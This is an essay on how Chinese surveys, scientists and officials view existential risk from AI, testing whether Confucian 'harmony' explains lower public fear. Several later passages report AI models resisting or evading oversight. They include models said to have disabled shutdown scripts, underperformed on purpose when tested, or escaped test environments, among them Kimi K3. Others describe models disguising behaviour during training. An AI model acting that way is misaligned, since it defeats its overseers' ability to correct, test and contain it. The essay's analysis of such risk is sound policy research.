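These figures don't represent the Chinese public. Zeng and Sun put the questionnaire online and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends. About 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development and another 27% in other natural sciences. Such a sample can show that many people hold both beliefs, but the share of the Chinese public that does could be far from 37%.

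Zeng is the leading advocate of harmony with AI in China, and he helped to recruit the respondents, which further complicates the findings. People in his circles may have known and shared his views. The phrase "coexist harmoniously" is also attractive, and some people may have agreed because saying no would feel unfriendly. But Zeng's contacts were probably also more familiar than most people with arguments about extinction, so his involvement may have raised both figures.

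The survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT. Zeng and Sun see the early date as an advantage because few people were discussing strong AI in 2021, so respondents gave their original thoughts. But people who haven't thought much about a subject are more easily influenced by how a question describes it. Most respondents also expected strong AI to arrive after 2050, if at all, which makes it easier to be relaxed or dramatic about it.

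### Students at Peking and Tsinghua universities

Three years later, Corvino and Li (2024) got a very different result in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* In April 2024, they surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Only 17.32% agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 63.71% disagreed and 18.97% were neutral or uncertain.

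The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction, and they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This is weak evidence that Chinese students are unusual, because AI also came last when Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked American adults a nearly identical question in 2023. Nuclear weapons and pandemics have killed many people, so it isn't surprising that people in both countries think of them first.

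When the students ranked the risks of AI, however, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, and came third when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings. This is compatible with the 17%, because rankings show how much people worry about one thing relative to others. A student who thinks every risk from AI is small still has to rank something near the top, and may choose extinction because it would be the worst outcome.

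More students wanted a worldwide pause in developing large AI systems (35%) than thought AI could threaten humanity's existence (17%). So at least half of those who supported a pause must have had other reasons. Measuring fear of extinction by support for a pause would overestimate that fear, at least in this group.

The young, educated students Corvino and Li surveyed in China had little fear of extinction, and 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. The harmony explanation would lead us to expect this, but Corvino and Li didn't ask about harmony. The students may simply have thought that AI was useful and not very powerful. Only half agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans.

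### How one country can produce both 68% and 17%

The two surveys differ in many ways that could affect their results. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses existential risks, so respondents had to imagine a system at least as capable as a human in every respect. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", which might bring to mind a chatbot or a delivery robot. A risk can also be small, so a person who thinks there is a 2% chance that strong AI would kill everyone could reasonably say that it poses an existential risk but that they aren't worried about it.

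It isn't clear whether the students were reporting worry or belief. Corvino and Li say the students were asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. A student could think the threat possible without worrying about it.

The students could also choose a neutral answer. But even if every neutral or uncertain student had said that AI could threaten humanity, the total would have been only 36%, so the neutral option cannot explain most of the gap.

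Different forecasts about AI cannot explain the whole gap either. About 76% of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought strong AI was achievable, and by the same arithmetic as before, at least 58% of them saw an existential risk. Among the students, about half thought AI would surpass human intelligence and 17% thought it could threaten humanity, so at most 35% of those who expected smarter-than-human AI can have seen such a threat. Even people with similar expectations about AI's abilities therefore gave quite different answers.

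Professors, AI developers and students at elite universities may also think differently about AI catastrophe from the general public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later. Because a similar gap may exist in China, it would be rash to treat students in Beijing as typical of the country.

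Time is the least likely explanation. AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2024, which would probably have increased concern unless people were reassured by using chatbots that made silly mistakes. I suspect the wording matters most, because in the newer surveys below, questions about dangerous AI also get a high figure, while questions about how serious a problem AI is get a low one. But nobody has tested this by giving both questions to similar people.

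Comparisons with American polls have the same difficulty. Corvino and Li say their extinction question closely follows one from the polling firm YouGov, in which 17% of American adults thought AI was very likely to cause human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. That combined 44% is hard to compare with the students' 17%, because the American question was about how likely extinction is and went to adults of all ages and levels of education. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov by asking about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years, so two polls of the same country can also differ a good deal.

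Some researchers think questions about extinction are biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer a survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions took the view of people who already believed in existential risk. He has a point about any poll that asks how likely extinction is, since people can infer from the question that somebody takes the idea seriously. But this affects measured levels of concern more than comparisons between groups. If the same leading question sways American and Chinese respondents about equally, the difference between their answers can still be informative.

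### Newer polls, and the case of Taiwan

Few polls on this subject cover China. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI in 2026 but did not include China, according to Chen (2026) in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. At least two surveys since 2025 do include China, and one includes a direct question about existential threats.

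GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Among Generation Z adults, 13% in China considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence" a very serious global problem, compared with 40% in the United States. The question doesn't mention extinction, so respondents could have been thinking of deepfakes or unemployment.

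GlobeScan's results give the Confucian argument a little support. In Japan, Vietnam, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore, which all have a substantial Confucian heritage, the share who consider the dangers very serious averages 20%, compared with 27% across the 27 other markets, excluding mainland China. But the five range from 12% in Japan to 30% in Singapore, and the shares in Italy and Thailand are as low as China's. People in Japan are also fairly pessimistic about AI's benefits, so young Japanese people can apparently have modest hopes for AI without being very alarmed by it.

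*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has the newest figures on existential threats. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for the study in early 2026. The study is mainly about military AI, but respondents also rated their agreement with statements about AI in general, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The sample included Taiwan, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey did not cover.

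| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.59 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.27 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job losses | 4.67 | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| AI will help humanity deal with existential threats | 5.14 | 5.03 | 4.44 |

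People in China are less worried than Americans about existential threats from AI, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Among the nine countries, only Italy has a lower average. But the Chinese average is still well above 4, the middle of the scale, so people in China don't dismiss the danger. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 60% of Chinese respondents agreed at least slightly that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with about three-quarters of Americans. Chinese respondents agreed with this more than with the claim that AI would cause widespread job losses.

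The results from Taiwan are the most useful for testing the harmony explanation. People there are nearly as hopeful as people on the mainland that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats, and much more hopeful than Americans. But they are closer to Americans in thinking that AI could be such a threat, and closer still in worrying about losing control over their lives. A shared tradition might therefore help explain why people in both places expect a lot from AI. It is a poor explanation of why people on the mainland are less afraid than Americans, because most of that gap also exists between the mainland and Taiwan.

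A defender of the Confucian explanation could reply that Taiwan is unusual in other ways. The military threat it faces may make its people quicker to see dangers of all kinds, and decades of democracy may have changed how they think about authority and technology. This is a reasonable reply, and one comparison cannot rule it out. But the defender would still have to explain why the Confucian tradition is strong enough in Taiwan to produce hope for harmony but does not also reduce fear of catastrophe.

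China's average is 0.69 points higher for the question about existential threats than for the one about losing control over our lives. One possible reason is the word "unchecked", since somebody who trusts the government to keep AI in check could agree that unchecked AI would be dangerous and still not expect to lose control. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Lily Kuo, The Straits Times, September 2026) describes a possible response to rogue AI in Beijing, which is to pull the plug, shut down the internet and round up the people responsible. Of the other eight countries, only Finland has a bigger difference between the two averages (0.80), and Finns are known for trusting their institutions. This pattern fits confidence in control better than harmony, though the questions differ in other ways, and people may find it easier to accept a frightening statement about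 humanity than one about their own lives.

Translation could explain some of the differences between countries. The questionnaire was written in German, and Ipsos translated it into English, then from English into the other languages. The German statement is that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, while the English and Chinese statements are that it could be. This may partly explain why Germans agreed less than most (5.03). The mainland and Taiwanese versions of the statement are almost identical, so translation probably doesn't explain the gap between them. A Chinese habit of choosing low or middling numbers is also an unlikely explanation, because Chinese respondents rated the benefits of AI higher than Americans did.

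### Whether expected benefits and perceived risks go together

Jungherr and colleagues also asked the same people about benefits and risks, which comes closer to the missing cross-tabulation. They combined four statements about benefits into one score and four about risks into another.

The nine-country study doesn't report how closely perceived benefits and perceived risks are related in China, but its variance inflation factor for perceived risks, 1.18 for all nine countries together, sets an upper limit. Perceived benefits and the seven other characteristics in the model, including age, education and attitudes to war, together account for only about 15% of the variation in how risky people think AI is (1 − 1/1.18 ≈ 0.15). Perceived benefits alone cannot account for more than that. Across the nine countries together, knowing how much good a person expects from AI tells you rather little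 about how much danger they see in it.

The result from the nine countries together is a reason to doubt that optimism and fear are opposite ends of one scale, although the relationship between them could be stronger in China, and expecting AI to bring economic growth is different from seeing it as a partner. People often assume such a scale when they treat Chinese enthusiasm for AI products as evidence of little fear of extinction.

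Jungherr and colleagues were also surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some people may think such a powerful technology too important to leave to other countries. That may be one reason so many of Zeng and Sun's respondents wanted strong AI despite the risk, although most of the benefits they mentioned had nothing to do with defence.

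### Whether respondents say what they think

People in China may give pollsters safe answers, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not fully control for this. They promised the students anonymity but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them between 3 and 20 yuan, so a cautious student might have wondered who else could see the answers.

Caution does not seem to have shaped the answers about AI very much. The students' most common first choice among the risks of AI was surveillance or loss of privacy. This is a more sensitive subject in China than extinction, so a frightened student would have had good reason to avoid it, though some may have been thinking of companies that collect data, which are much safer to criticize. In the Ipsos survey, about 5% of Chinese respondents gave no rating for the statement about existential threats, compared with about 11% of Americans, so there is no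 sign that people in China were avoiding the question.

However, people may also give whichever answer seems safest. On the same seven-point scale, Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 on average for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated theirs 4.64. Many people in China no doubt feel this way, but some may have chosen the answer they knew would look best. If so, they could have been equally careful when answering questions about AI, which is a national priority.

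A Chinese survey respondent who wanted to please the authorities could find official language for either fearing or dismissing an AI catastrophe. Xi Jinping called in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that two months later China dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". Self-censorship may therefore make the survey figures less reliable without clearly raising or lowering them, and it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap with the United States.

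A list experiment would help to measure how many people fear AI catastrophe without any individual revealing a view on it. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only *how many* they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, that AI may one day destroy humanity. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the fifth. Researchers could then compare the 40% with answers to a direct question. The method needs large samples because the difference between two averages is a noisy estimate.

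Chinese opinion may also have changed since these surveys. In September 2026, Chinese media carried a Global Times report, translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), on researchers at the American company Anthropic who warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In an American poll that month, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Sputnik's Chinese-language service reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. None of the Chinese surveys above is recent enough to compare with this poll. Any difference between the American figures and the Beijing students' answers from 2024 could reflect two and a half years of news as well as a difference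 between the countries.

### A question that would test the link

Zeng and Sun could settle part of the matter without a new survey by publishing how the 1,032 people who answered in 2021 divide between hope and fear. A better test would need new questions. AI can't both live in harmony with humans and destroy them, so anyone who thinks one outcome very likely has to think the other unlikely. Researchers who asked about both would find that hope goes with less fear, but only because the two questions are nearly the same.

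They should instead measure hope through something that is compatible with catastrophe, such as how far people see today's AI as a partner. Later in the questionnaire they should ask for two probabilities:

1. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that someone will build AI that surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence this century?
2. If someone does, how likely is it that this AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people?

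The second question separates people who trust advanced AI from people who doubt it will arrive. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 10% and 80%. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 8%, so they would give the same answer in a poll that asked only about catastrophe. But the first expects very powerful AI and thinks it will probably be safe, while the second thinks such AI would probably be catastrophic but is calm because it seems unlikely to arrive. The harmony explanation applies to the first person. The second resembles the sceptics among Song's philosophers and the Chinese researchers described in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which interviewees who knew the Chinese field reported widespread doubt that AI would rapidly improve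 itself.

If the harmony explanation is right, people in China who see AI as a partner should give a lower answer to the second question than others there with similar trust in the government and similar experience of AI. If they differ only on the first question, their lower fear comes from a forecast about technology. Answers would probably vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, researchers would need about 565 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

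Researchers could use the same survey to explain the gap between 68% and 17% at little extra cost. They would ask a random half of the respondents Zeng and Sun's question about strong AI and the other half Corvino and Li's question about machines with AI. Any large difference between the halves would have to come from the wording.

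## Warnings of catastrophe from Chinese scientists and officials

In July 2023 Yi Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. He said the long-term risk arose because people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades.

Zeng had already signed two open letters that year. In March, he and other signatories asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems. In May, he joined others in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a March 2024 interview he said a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". In April 2026 he said there was still no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe.

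These quotations come from a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose them to show that China would cooperate on the problem, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion, but the memo's footnotes cite the original sources.

### How Zeng's warnings fit his hope for harmony

Zeng's harmony programme is meant to prevent the danger he described to the Security Council, that a superintelligence may have no reason to protect people. He hopes to give it one by building machines with a sense of self, empathy and altruism. In the comparison with ants, people rarely hate the ants but build roads over anthills because the ants' interests don't matter to them. For Zeng, harmony is a relation in which each side's interests matter to the other, and without it people may go extinct.

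Zeng's lecture slides reflect this by moving from "passive" risk prevention to "active" symbiosis. He warns that an AI that can evolve by itself might exploit human limitations to reach its goal, change the goal, or destroy people before they notice, so he says people must keep "meaningful and sufficient" control. But he also wants red lines for humans, and on one slide he asks whether human control is itself bringing catastrophe and links to a film about military AI. He thinks it will be even harder for people to adapt to a shared future than for AI to learn human values, because human minds evolve so slowly.

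On the slide that traces harmony to Confucius, he translates the classical idiom about pulling together as "Being on Noah's ark for a shared future", a reference to a story in which the passengers had to get along because everyone outside the ark drowned.

In the 2023 symbiosis principles, Zeng and his co-authors argued that superintelligence would probably surpass humans in empathy and altruism. This is compatible with his warning about a superintelligence that sees people as ants only if the principles describe an AI that developers have raised according to Zeng's plan and the warning describes one that they haven't.

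Timing matters most for the harmony explanation. Zeng thinks harmony with superintelligence is possible but may take decades to prepare. Someone who agrees with him but expects superintelligence within ten years would have good reason to be afraid. Belief in harmony reduces fear only in people who think harmony will come before superintelligence or needs no preparation.

Zeng made his April 2026 remark to an American audience. He and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, according to *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). Andrew Yao's career suggests that Chinese scientists do not save such warnings for foreigners.

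### Andrew Yao and China's AI safety association

Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. In July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main showcase for the industry, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and asked whether they could be sure of living with it. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

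Yao asks whether people can live with a new species. Writers on harmony usually answer yes, but Yao treats the question as open and thinks the answer depends on what people do. Nothing in Singer and colleagues' profile of him suggests that he got either the question or his concern from Confucius.

His contacts abroad are a more likely influence. In 2023 he helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is also at Tsinghua. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute, lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In earlier statements, the group warned of existential risk. In its London statement, from April 2026, it concentrates on attackers who use AI and says that people with limited technical skill could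 have some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

Yao, Zeng and Xue also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer and colleagues describe as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it and said it had government support.

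At the launch, the association presented six proposals. One calls for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version has equivalent words (灾难性或生存性风险), so the drafters did not add them only for foreigners. The association's name does change with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists are genuinely worried, but think the government's support comes mostly from a wish to take part in international discussions. As of June 2025, they could find no staff, research teams or budget belonging to the association itself, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

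### Official language about losing control

Chinese officials have also become more explicit about AI escaping human control. The 2023 wording in the table comes from MIRI's memo, and the 2024 and 2025 wording comes from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The rest comes from the Chinese texts and the official English text of Xi's speech.

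| Date | Speaker or document | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people need a stop button |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | This could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
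| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Governments must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI is already speeding up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what humans can foresee and control |
| November 2026 | Website of the party journal Qiushi | AI may develop goals that people did not expect and threaten human survival |

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a speech to the World AI Conference, describes AI as a "trusted tool" and a "fine steed" that should gallop with speed and stability. Zhang compared AI to a wild horse, whereas Xi's horse is under the control of a rider, even if the rider is fond of it. The speech does not go on to discuss harmony between humans and AI, although one of its opening questions, "How to get along with thinking machines?", could easily have introduced the subject.

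Xi used the language of harmony only for relations between countries. He said that "a single string cannot make music" and that AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than a solo. Yan Ying used almost the same image for harmony, so Xi's speechwriters had a classical idea of harmony available, and they applied it to governments, much as the Beijing AI Principles did in 2019.

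TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed of these texts. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it with research institutes and companies, guided by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). None of its five governing principles mentions harmony. The first calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development", and the fifth repeats Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control.

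In a box on unexpected behaviour, the framework also cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of their test environment and into real systems. Yet it also makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and its proposal on catastrophic risk is to study guidelines that countries could agree on.

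Two months later Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A follow-up on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the journal doesn't call for slowing AI development.

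In June the same website had published a much calmer set of essays from the party magazine Red Flag Manuscripts, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Its editors' note recommends "harmonious coexistence of humans and machines" (人机和谐共生), and in the first essay Yang Jianlei dismisses the panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding. His reason is that AI has no mind of its own and is a tool of production in Marx's sense, and he wants readers to stop treating it as anything like a person. His reassurance therefore depends on AI not being a partner to humans, even though the pairing of harmony and reassurance looks like what the harmony explanation predicts.

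Experts who write in the state press now often assume that AI can be dangerous even if it is only a tool. *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), a report on the Guangming website, covers a talk by Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but unlike Zhao Tingyang, he doesn't think a machine has to be self-aware to be dangerous. He argues that if an AI agent gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it.

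The Guangming Daily, which carried Zeng's essay on harmony in January 2021, has also published a warning about artificial general intelligence. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, argues in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) that society can't accept AI that is general in ability but out of control. He doubts that developers can build general AI first and add safeguards later, because a model may disguise its behaviour during training. Fan's article would have been surprising in 2021, but two articles in one newspaper don't establish a trend.

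### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Confucian teaching about harmony stayed the same over these three years, so it can't by itself explain why official warnings changed. In explaining the change, Singer and colleagues emphasize contact with foreign scientists and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China signed a declaration on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The first framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario came ten months later.

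AI itself also changed. The behaviour that TC260 describes in 2026 was mostly speculation in 2023, and Chinese systems now show some of it. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

Any explanation based on old cultural differences has trouble accounting for how the Chinese and American governments talked about AI risk in early 2025. In January, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, and a few weeks later Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In April, China's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". For a time, then, the Chinese government sounded more worried than the American one. If Confucian harmony makes people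 calmer about AI, it apparently had little effect on the Chinese officials who quote it. Among the public, however, Americans remained more worried than people in China throughout.

One reasonable defense of the harmony explanation is that Confucian tradition might slow the growth of concern without stopping it, and that Chinese officials would otherwise have spoken up sooner. This is hard to test because nobody can observe China without that tradition. The 2019 Beijing principles, which already mentioned superintelligence, are some evidence against such a delay.

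The other reply is that tradition may shape how people express their concern. In his speech, for example, Xi quoted an old saying that the wise adapt to changing times, then called for measures against loss of control. Bing Song treats this openness to change as a reason for calm about AI, but Xi used it to urge vigilance. However, the officials' other images come from around the world. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that AI could be an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" or a "Pandora's Box", and compared reckless competition to a "gray rhino", an American author's term for an obvious danger that people ignore.

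Confidence that people can keep control of AI if they try has stayed fairly constant. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as "powerful but governable". A stable Confucian tradition could help explain this confidence, but so could a political system that has long presented itself as able to manage anything. The texts cover laws, monitoring and emergency response rather than harmony between humans and machines.

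Forecasts of AI progress may also explain some of the calm. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. Similarly, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match humans but not to go far beyond them. Like the calm of Song's sceptics, this calm should fade as the models improve.

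### The same test for warnings and for harmony

Sceptics dismiss "harmony" as a party formula, written partly for foreigners and useful to China. All of this applies to the warnings as well.

The warnings have also become stock phrases, and writing "always under human control" in September 2026 was as politically safe as writing "harmony" in 2019. The summary of the Politburo's 2025 study session called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi used nearly the same list in July 2026, and TC260 repeated it two months later in its framework's principle on loss of control. The framework's first paragraph also takes a phrase about the "enormous power" of intelligent technologies from Xi's speech.

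Many of the warnings also had an international audience and served a diplomatic purpose. Fortune (2026) reports Xi's speech alongside his objections to American-led restrictions on technology. MIRI's quotation from Xi on keeping AI under human control ends just before he asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", his usual complaint about such restrictions. TC260 lists export controls among the safety risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

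Chinese outlets are less receptive to warnings from American companies. The Global Times, a party newspaper, published Zeng's Security Council statement in July 2023. In September 2026 it called Anthropic's appeal to slow down AI development a "Cold War" tactic. Both concerned much the same danger, but the slowdown Anthropic called for might have held China back.

Anyone who discounts the word "harmony" for these reasons must also discount the warnings, and cannot cite them as proof that China is afraid. Likewise, anyone who takes Xi's warning at face value can't dismiss "human-machine harmony" in the national principles merely because a government committee wrote it. If both are mostly official framing, neither reveals much about what officials believe.

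The warnings about losing control of AI are somewhat more credible than the promises of harmony. They fit poorly with a national campaign to put AI into everything, whereas promises of harmony help the campaign, and people are generally more believable when they say something inconvenient. But the warnings aren't wholly inconvenient to a government that likes control, since they justify more regulation. A better reason to take them seriously is that some are specific. TC260 would look foolish if the claim that a model disabled its own shutdown script were false. Official statements about harmony rarely contain anything that could prove embarrassing in this way.

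### Conduct that would show what officials mean

Warnings are easy to issue, so rules, staff and funding are better evidence that the concern is serious. Convincing evidence would include compulsory tests for loss of control before a company releases a powerful model, an agency with the power to halt training, and public funding for research on control. The best evidence would be a rule that slowed down a leading Chinese company.

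In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other departments issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision to users. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. The 2026 ethics reviews also cover human control.

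Other measures require less. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first framework to a "declaration". Chinese standards allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, but The Straits Times mentions no proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside companies. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements.

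This record doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, because a government can believe in a danger and still think other problems are more urgent. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that general AI could escape control but gives the problem a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. Modest spending is consistent with that view, but harder to reconcile with Yao's expectation that people will be eliminated if they do nothing.

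The state's commitment to harmony should be tested the same way, and it does much worse. If officials meant that AI should be a partner, they might fund research on machines that care about people, or make rules about what people owe to advanced AI. They might at least add harmony to the ethics reviews, which leave it out. Officials might reply that partnership with superintelligence is too distant to need rules yet. That is fair, but they can use the think tank's ranking to make the same excuse for doing little about loss of control.

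Zeng passes both tests better than the government does. His slides cite his group's experiments on self-recognition, empathy for pain and early altruistic behavior in machines, published from 2017 to 2023. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. This is good evidence that he means both his warnings and his hopes.

The government may soon face a harder test over AI that improves itself. TC260 warned about such AI in September 2026, and jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Fang proposes letting an AI improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. If regulators made this law, Zhipu would have to wait for human approval of each upgrade while its American competitors went ahead.
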